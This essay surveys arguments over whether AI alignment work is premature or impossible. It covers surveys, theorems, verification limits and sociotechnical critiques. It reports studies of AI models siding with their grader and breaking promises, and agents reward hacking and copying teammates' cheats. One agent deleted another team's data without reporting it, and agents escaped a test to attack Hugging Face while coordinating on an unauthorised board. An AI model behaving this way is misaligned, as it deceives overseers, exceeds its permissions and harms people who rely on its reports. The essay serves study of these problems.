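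In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars may become overpopulated one day, but nobody has landed there yet. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison fits only if somebody is trying to build general intelligence. DeepMind had been trying since 2010, and OpenAI started at the end of 2015.

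Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger objection. In 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers made jets extremely reliable only after they had built some. Frank Whittle did apply for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but his engine did not run until 1937, and nobody could have told from his drawings how turbine blades would wear after a thousand hours of use. Engineers learn how a machine fails mostly by running it, so safety work done before the machine exists may be wasted.

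### What AI researchers thought

Most AI researchers seem to have held a milder version of this view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of these, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable at the time. These answers are consistent if many respondents thought, like LeCun, that it was too early for such work.

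The survey respondents were poor judges of how much time was left, however. Grace and colleagues combined their forecasts and found a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The wording of the question mattered even more. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for the chance by a given year gave answers that implied 34 years. Waiting until the machines are closer would require more reliable forecasts.

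Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey. About 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In a smaller survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

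### A proof that most machine learning was safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to replace such opinions with a theorem. They reported in 2020 that practitioners generally considered it premature to discuss the safety of machines that did not exist. They asked instead which existing methods could already cause the problem. They were worried about a learner that changes the world to raise its score, which they called "strategic" misalignment.

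Their definition uses an imaginary verifier, which takes a sequence of world states and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 if it is catastrophic. Behaviour is δ-aligned if it produces an acceptable sequence with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition also needs a "buffered environment", such as a simulator, which stands in for the real world during training. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in a buffered environment and its final behaviour is δ-aligned there. They count any harm the system later does in the real world as a side effect or misuse, of the kind that any technology can bring.

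They proved that learning from a fixed body of data is non-strategic, provided the data were acceptable to begin with. For a program that learns to label photographs, the buffered environment repeatedly draws a photograph and its correct label from the collection, and the program answers. Its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The verifier receives only the photographs and the correct labels, so its verdict is the same whatever the program has learned.

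The proof is correct, but it works because the verifier never receives the program's answers. A language model that completed every sentence with a threat would also pass. The theorem does establish that a learner of this kind cannot raise its score by changing the world while it trains. That was a real difference from reinforcement learning, where the system's actions affect what happens next.

For reinforcement learning in a simulator they needed a further assumption, that a person who watches a sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. Suppose that more than a fraction δ of the sequences are bad. The chance that m randomly chosen ones all look fine is then at most

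(1 − δ)^m ≤ e^(−δm)

A person has to watch about 300 sequences and find nothing wrong to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of sequences are bad, since ln(20)/0.01 ≈ 300. The same confidence that no more than one in a million is bad takes about 3 million sequences. They also warned that a person may not notice the harm, as with the chatbot that slowly makes its users duller. They called all reinforcement learning in the real world unsafe.

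The paper also described a dangerous method that needed no new science, although it is remembered, if at all, as a reassurance. A company would train a system on masses of data until it was good enough to release, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a reward function that the public could not see. Chatbot developers have since followed much of this method, although most of their reinforcement learning uses prepared tasks rather than live users. The theorem about fixed data doesn't cover the reinforcement learning stage. The result for simulators covers it only if the simulator isolates the system from the real world and good behaviour in the simulator carries over to the real world.

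### Counting possible goals

An AI that behaves well in training may not behave well afterwards, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of an argument that some writers on AI risk drew from this: a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and few of them are compatible with human survival, so the AI will probably have one of the others unless something in training favours those few. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, used a looser version in a 2023 report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely pursue its own. He thought so many goals would lead to scheming that people should take seriously the chance that training would produce one of them.

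Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has learned to sort 100 photographs into cats and dogs, and then gets 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would get about half of the new photographs right, and its chance of getting at least 90 right would be less than one in ten thousand trillion. Real networks regularly do that well, so the labellings are not equally likely, and counting them cannot show which ones training favours.

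Defenders answered that engineers had spent years finding networks and training methods that generalise well, while nobody had done the same work to prevent scheming. That is partly true, but Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that standard image networks could memorise random labels, yet generalised well on real ones even without the usual measures against memorising. Belrose and Pope were right that counting the possible results of training does not show how likely each one is.

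Training may favour a goal other than the one the developer had in mind. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The goal of going right had fitted the training as well as the goal of getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. The failure was real, but an ordinary change to the training, moving the coin in a small share of the levels, greatly reduced it.

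A more recent version of the charge that the danger is imaginary is that predictions of it can't be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. The essay argues that they rely on analogies, such as one with evolution, and offer no theory that data could refute. Some supporters of AI safety work have had similar doubts. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel as thinking that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers that people had staked on them.

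The complaint is fair about the final outcome, since nobody can safely test it, but smaller claims that lead up to it can be tested. One is that a model trained to score well will come to care about the score, or at least behave as if it did.

### Machines that misread wishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the standard illustration of the old worry, which comes from Disney's *Fantasia*. A robot has to fill a cauldron, and its reward is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The robot floods the whole workplace, because more water slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. Chatbots don't behave like this when people ask them to do things. In his newsletter in December 2023, Ng described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asking it to reduce carbon emissions, and trying to get it to conclude that people were the problem. GPT-4 chose a publicity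 campaign instead. Ng considered the chance that an AI would wipe people out by accident, while pursuing a badly specified goal, to be vanishingly small.

Matthew Barnett drew a more careful conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 should have convinced people at MIRI that one part of alignment was easier than they had expected. He said they had expected it to be very hard to obtain a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and that anyone could now get something close to this by asking GPT-4. He explicitly said he was not claiming they had believed AI would fail to understand human values, though many readers thought he was.

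The usual reply is that the difficulty was always to make a machine care about what people want, not to make it understand. The earlier texts mostly support this. Rob Bensinger titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make people happy and which does so by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the AI may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is what they wrote in the code. Soares made the same point in a MIRI paper on learning values, warning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

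In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man uses a wish-granting device to get his mother away from a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The device has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood him. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include nearly everything the man cares about, which is more than he could ever write down.

Barnett has a point here. These writers mostly assumed that somebody would have to supply the goal before there was a machine that understood it. With language models, pretraining supplies the understanding first, and the developer can then use it to train the model, as in Constitutional AI, where a model judges outputs against written principles. So specifying a goal has become easier than the warnings suggested. But the judge is still only approximately right, and Gao and colleagues showed that strong optimisation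 against an approximate judge can make the results worse. Even a good judge doesn't guarantee that the model it trains will share its standards, so whether a model that understands a goal will also care about it is as open a question as it was in 2013.

### Siding with the grader

By 2026 researchers could test for something close to the difference between knowing and caring. In training, a "grader", usually another program or model, scores a model's work. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that tries to get a high score from the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about the grader.

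Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. They used documents rather than a line in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the line or recognise it as a test. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

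| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would show the opposite pattern, with more broken promises in the right-hand column. The later version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and sided with the grader anyway. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to grow during training. Højmark and colleagues found that an open model trained to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

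These were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, so the figures do not describe any product. The test may also become less reliable, since a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. But the result still undermines the reassurance people might take from watching a simulator. A person could watch 300 training runs in which grader and developer agree, find all of them acceptable, and learn nothing about what the model will do when the two disagree. The remedy that worked for the coin may also fail here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well however much the developer varies the tasks.

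Bostrom imagined a machine with a single final goal that someone had written down. Nobody wrote "please the grader" into o3, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the setting. The same model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat and an imagined grader when a task resembles its training.

### How often agents cheat

"Reward hacking" means getting a high score, or a task marked as done, without doing what was asked. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the best of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

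One case Faisal reports could almost have come from the old stories. An agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It did so, but it ignored what any employee would have known to check and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. It finished without reporting this.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored 8.0% and 18.6%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of building capable agents. But even the lowest rate, 0.8%, matters at scale. If everyday work prompted cheating as often as these scenarios do, which it probably doesn't, a company running a million tasks a day would have 8,000 cases of cheating daily.

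Cheating also spoils tests of what models can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations. A model that appears to have solved a hard problem may have found a way round it. Forecasts of how far off dangerous systems are depend partly on such tests, so current alignment failures make it harder to judge whether worry about alignment is premature.

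An agent's tendency to cheat can depend on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had only ever seen an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

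This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that pursues one objective whatever its surroundings. It is more like what happens in an office when people see a colleague get away with something.

The same mixture of pressure to finish and bad example appeared outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the models hacked their way out of a test OpenAI was running. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. At least one of them understood that people had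 not meant it to do this, as its remark about the "intended scope" shows.

The "buffered environment", as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it, was not fully isolated from the real world. Their theorem assumes that a system can't reach the real world during training or testing, which was a natural assumption in 2020. They were thinking of simulated games and roads, but a test of hacking ability has to involve a system that is good at getting past barriers.

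### How much of the objection survives

LeCun did not change his mind as language models improved. In May 2024 he wrote that people needed the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on a different approach. He may be right about language models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed controlling however intelligent they were.

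His own alternative to language models unexpectedly supports the concerns of the people he criticises. In a 2022 paper he proposed machines that plan by minimising a cost, part of which their designers would build in permanently, and he has since argued that built-in guardrails would make such machines safe. These machines are much closer than chatbots to the optimiser described in the early warnings. If they do replace language models, somebody will have to write down the costs and the guardrails, and the problem in Yudkowsky's burning building example will be relevant again.

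The claim that the problem is too far off to study no longer holds, because researchers now measure misaligned behaviour in existing systems, compare it across models, and track how its rate changes with training. The claim was arguably wrong even when Ng made it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, several of whom were worried about far more advanced AI, trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. RLHF for chatbots grew out of that work, which came five years before ChatGPT.

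But they did this with real, if simple, programs, and here LeCun's turbojet analogy holds up well. Theorists of the 2000s and early 2010s foresaw that a strong optimiser would exploit any gap between its score and what people wanted, but they did not foresee an agent that knows what people want, usually does it, and cheats more after seeing a teammate cheat. Nobody was likely to discover that without running such an agent.

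## Whether alignment can be guaranteed

Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but no number of tests can prove that it will never misbehave elsewhere. Some critics conclude that alignment is impossible in principle and that people trying to solve it are working on a false problem. They argue from the theory of computation, the limits of evidence, or moral philosophy.

### What no program can decide

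In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) used this result to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people.

Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

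1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The first step harms nobody. The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops on I. The checker's output for the new program would therefore show whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

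Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof only needs a different second step. For example, if the second step prints an X, the proof shows that no program can always tell whether another will ever print the letter X. If a program that does nothing already has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.

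The theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible program. It also implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether that program adds numbers correctly, yet engineers can prove that a particular calculator does. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the theorem rules out a general test for superintelligence too, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a similar result about certifying that a system has general intelligence. If undecidability made alignment a false problem, it would make building general intelligence a false problem too.

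Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use their phones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and might run any program. Their doubt is a good reason for caution, but it does not follow from the theorem. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and argues from Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a computer that can run any program can still behave predictably if, for example, it only ever runs payroll software.

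### Checking a finite network

Rice's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that released language models can take in only a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Checking such a model is possible in principle but may take too long. Deciding whether a neural network ever breaks even a simple rule is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

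*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking is this hard even for networks only four units wide. If a network's output feeds back into it with no time limit, the problem becomes undecidable.

Agarwal argues that an alignment checker can be any two of sound (never passing a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast, but not all three.

| What the checker gives up | Example | Consequence |
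|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact solvers | They may take exponentially long on large networks |
| Completeness | Methods that bound the output over a limited range of inputs | They leave some good systems uncertified |
| Soundness | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | They can pass a misaligned system |

Part of the argument is that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned program with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a checker that tries none of these inputs cannot tell them apart.

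But anyone who opens the program can read the threshold, so this part of the argument limits testing from the outside, not checkers that use a network's weights. Agarwal's experiment used such a checker, which certified a small network on 49% of the intended region, an area containing infinitely many inputs. It could not certify the whole region, but this does not show that the task was hard, because an exact solver could check the whole region quickly. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, on each of which the output is a linear function.

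Agarwal is right that nobody can currently certify a large language model on every input, since the model has far too many pieces, and that developers should state what their safety tests don't cover.

### Programs built to be checked

Developers choose which programs to build, so they do not have to certify arbitrary ones. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem. They propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many systems with proven properties.

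Their simplest design adds a "judge" program that inspects each of a model's outputs. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a fixed answer that the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, the system can never return an output that the judge rejects, whatever happens inside the model. Testing every input instead would be infeasible, because even 300 bits of input, about 37 characters of text, allow 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

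The proof is useful only to the extent that the judge captures human values. Melo and colleagues assume a judge that does, and they say that defining one is the main difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when somebody runs the model in a loop, as AI agents do, unless something forces the loop to end, such as a limit on the number of steps. They claim to have made alignment possible to check, but not to have solved it.

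Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a check covers the system only as it is now. If a system can rewrite itself freely, no procedure can always tell in advance whether the next version will still be safe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the changes. Developers could allow only a small set of approved changes, or stop the system after each change and check the new version before it resumes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both options and objects that they reduce capability or take time. They do, but aircraft makers accept similar drawbacks when they submit a redesigned wing for approval before anyone flies with it.

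### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification states what must not happen, the world model describes how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, so the proposal does not depend on certainty. The world model can leave things out, but its simplifications should err on the side of caution.

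Großmann objects that an accurate world model is a strong assumption. In his example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work could now help someone do harm. A world model built before the pathogen was known would not have included it.

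*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested a guarantee that limits how much edits to a text can change a system's numerical representation of it. The mathematics was sound, but the assumption behind it held for only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. Such a guarantee is still useful if the system can check whether the assumption holds before relying on it.

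Formal guarantees suit narrow systems best. Engineers use formal proofs in railway control, where they can list the tracks, trains and signals. Nobody has a comparable list for an assistant that can talk with anyone on any subject.

### Rules that fit all the evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 that no evidence can establish that a language model is aligned. He illustrated this in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) with two rules: tell humans the truth, and tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie. Both rules produce the same behaviour until that moment. Any later date would work as well, so infinitely many misaligned rules fit whatever researchers have observed. Arvan thinks that studying a model's inner workings does not help, because that evidence also comes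 from a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the rule that all emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Because more than one rule fits the observations, the problem doesn't meet Hadamard's requirement of a unique solution.

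But the puzzle applies to everything people learn from experience. A bridge that has stood for fifty years might follow a rule that it stands only until next Tuesday, and a medicine that has passed its trials might turn poisonous the same day. The puzzle also applies to Arvan's own remedy, because the evidence that deterrence works is equally consistent with its working only until next Tuesday. He thinks people can make AI behave acceptably only in the way they make each other behave, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

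An infinite number of misaligned rules does not make misalignment likely either. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* used the photographs of cats and dogs to show that counting the rules that fit the training data does not reveal which ones training favours.

A version of Arvan's worry survives these replies because language models, unlike bridges, can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. This gives a specific reason to suspect that a model will behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers can investigate such a suspicion. In Volkswagen's case, they measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. Arvan is also right that nobody has tested how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, and a simulation may not show how it would.

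### The specification trap

Spizzirri argues that no reward function, constitution or other description of values can produce robust alignment by itself. Alignment is robust, in his sense, if a system keeps the same commitments as it becomes more capable, meets new situations and gains access to tools. He identifies two problems besides the gap between facts and values: values conflict without a common scale, and the concepts in a specification stop fitting the world as AI changes it. He calls the second the extended frame problem, after a 1969 puzzle about how a program can determine what an action leaves unchanged.

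A developer might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its answers clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, the specification doesn't determine whether those explanations count as transparent. More human ratings won't help if the raters can't tell which explanations are faithful.

Spizzirri calls this combination a trap because solving any one of the problems requires solving the others. A developer who wants to learn values from data needs the data to converge, but people's values conflict. Weighing the conflicting values requires a justification for the weights, which can't be derived from facts about behaviour. The concepts may also shift after the developer settles on an answer. He argues that constant revision only turns "a static trap into a moving trap".

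He would prefer systems to develop values through interaction, somewhat as children do. He admits that developers would still have to specify the training environment and the criteria for success, that the values might turn out badly, and that checking them would be at least as hard. He accepts these risks because people can study and reduce them. But people can also study and reduce the failures of a written specification, so by the same reasoning he should accept a constitution that its developer keeps revising. His argument counts against a complete and permanent specification, which Anthropic, for one, does not claim to have written.

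### One failure in a million

Engineers rarely promise that a system will never fail. Aviation regulators, for example, ask that a fault that would destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. An AI developer could likewise state an acceptable failure rate and give evidence that its system meets it.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the impossibility results still hold when a small error rate is allowed. That may be true of a procedure that has to judge every possible system correctly. A developer can still estimate one system's failure rate by sampling, if the sample resembles real use and the system behaves the same way during tests as it does in use.

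Großmann makes the stronger objection that even very rare failures add up. If a model fails once in a million uses, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. How much 1,000 failures matter depends on their severity, since attacks on hospitals would do far more harm than clumsy answers.

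The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail will often make others fail. Suppose a million copies face each of 1,000 situations, for a billion uses in total, and all the copies in a situation succeed or fail together.

| How failures occur | Average per billion uses | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | Almost always between 900 and 1,100 separate failures |
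| A million copies at a time | 1,000 | Usually none, but about a 0.1% chance of a million or more |

Ordinary software already fails in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Shared weaknesses also make backups less useful. If two independent monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. But a second monitor that is a copy of the first may miss the same actions, so that together they still miss one in 1,000.

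These numbers are compatible with the idea of acceptable risk, but an average failure rate is not enough information to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A developer also has to say how bad a failure could be and how many copies could fail together. It can reduce both by limiting what each agent may do, releasing new models gradually, and using different kinds of monitors.

### What "solved" could mean

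The results about computation do not show that alignment is ill-posed. Once someone has defined harm, a given program either causes it or does not, even if no method can determine which in every case. Aligned systems can exist, and some simple ones can be proved aligned. Arvan's argument identifies a failure of uniqueness, but scientists in every field deal with this by adding assumptions, such as that a material will not change its behaviour without a cause. The critics are right that any plan that depends on a universal guarantee is flawed, but their objection does not apply when the aim is to keep risk below a stated limit.

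Some of the people most worried about AI never based their case on alignment being impossible. *The Control Problem* quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2022 that his list of dangers was not a claim about what is "impossible in principle". He meant that people were not on course to solve alignment in time, on the first attempt that mattered.

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children, staying married and running an economy, which all take work for as long as they last. The comparison fits systems that developers keep retraining as users' values change. But parents can apologise and central banks can reverse a decision, whereas people might get no second chance with a system that seized control. This is why MIRI wants a solution before development continues.

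That demand makes sense even without a proof that holds for all time. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and airlines keep inspecting it afterwards. AI developers could similarly be required to show, before training or releasing a system, that the chance of an irreversible disaster is below some limit, and then to keep checking. Showing this would be much harder than in aviation, where engineers can draw on decades of crashes and test most parts until they break.

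## Whether safety is a property of the model

System safety engineers and scholars of science and technology studies think safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, so researchers who try to align the model are working on the wrong object. Aviation regulators certify aircraft, but they also license pilots, check airlines' maintenance and control the airspace, because a sound aircraft can still crash if people fly or repair it badly.

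Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts interact. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is a standard example. Its legs probably jolted the landing sensors when they unfolded high above the surface, and the software treated the resulting signal as touchdown and shut down the engines. The legs, sensors and software each worked as designed, but nobody had programmed the software to ignore signals caused by the unfolding.

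### Five traps

Computer science students learn early to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever lies outside it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this habit misleads researchers who try to build fair machine learning systems, and they described five traps it can lead them into. They held that fairness is a property of social settings such as a court or a hiring process, so a tool can be judged fair only within the setting where people use it.

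| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the output | A guarantee about a bail score ignores the judge who reads it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a place with other customs | French engineers designed generators without considering how West African villages would share and pay for electricity |
| Formalism | Treating one formula as the whole meaning of fairness | Counting dismissals can't show whether an employer dismissed people for their race |
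| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges who see a score for dangerousness may think less about rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | A court refines its prediction of missed hearings when defendants miss them because they are poor |

The bail score is their main example. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge then decides whether to release the person. Suppose the program marks 30 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. The judge detains all 30 in one group but releases ten of the 30 in the other because she finds them sympathetic. The court now detains 30% of one group and 20% of the other, even though the designers' guarantee of no disparity still holds for the recommendations.

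Changing the program won't fix this unless the designers know how the judge decides, and her habits may change once she is used to seeing scores. Selbst and colleagues therefore want designers to treat at least one social element as part of the system, along with the technical one. Here, designers would test what judges do with the score as well as the score itself.

They concede that a box containing everything would be useless, so somebody has to decide what to include. But they go too far when they call it a category error to apply "fair" to a tool. If the program had marked 40 people in one group and 20 equally risky people in the other, a judge who followed it faithfully would have produced an unfair result because of a fault in the program.

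### Three ways to be vague about safety

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extended the argument from fairness to safety. They start from the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove its grains one at a time. "Safe" is vague in the same way, for example when a company has to decide how fast its delivery robots may go on pavements. Philosophers have three main accounts of what vagueness is, and Dobbe and colleagues match each to a way of designing AI.

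| Account of vagueness | What it implies about a safe speed | Feedback its supporters favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact limit exists, but nobody knows it yet | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour | Some behaviour is hard to observe, and some observation is intrusive |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No single scale covers quick deliveries and a blind pedestrian's confidence | Refusal to accept the system | Refusal alone doesn't tell anyone what to build instead |
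| Semantic indeterminism | Each community fixes the limit by how it uses the word "safe" | Checking that outcomes are equitable | Somebody must still decide whose usage applies |

Dobbe and colleagues place Russell's three principles in the first row, because designing a machine to be uncertain about human preferences still assumes that there is something definite to find out. Their own position borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when neither option is better but the two are not equal, as with two very different careers. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that when the people affected have different interests and unequal power, a hard choice is political, and developers should not settle it alone while appearing to make a technical decision.

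Dobbe and colleagues ask developers for commitments at four points. Before any design work, the robot company should decide who takes part, including enough people while still being able to reach a decision. The epistemic kind of vagueness matters most when engineers choose what the robot can detect. A robot that recognises faces might avoid collisions better, but residents may not want it to. The semantic kind matters when engineers choose the tests, since a robot can meet its written specification and still frighten people on a real street. The ontic kind matters once the robots are running. People who dislike a product can sometimes stop using it, which Dobbe and colleagues call exit, or object and be heard, which they call voice. Pedestrians can hardly stop using pavements, so the company owes them a voice. At every stage, the company should still have the option not to build the robot.

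The framework is useful for finding political choices in what look like engineering details. But it consists mostly of questions and has no rule for telling when a developer has listened enough. A company could hold every meeting the framework requires and still build the robot it had originally planned.

### What investigators found after real accidents

In 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda for technical safety work. They sorted accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems, by where in the technical design process something had gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared this scheme with real cases.

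In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a marked crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to take over in such cases, was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at the company.

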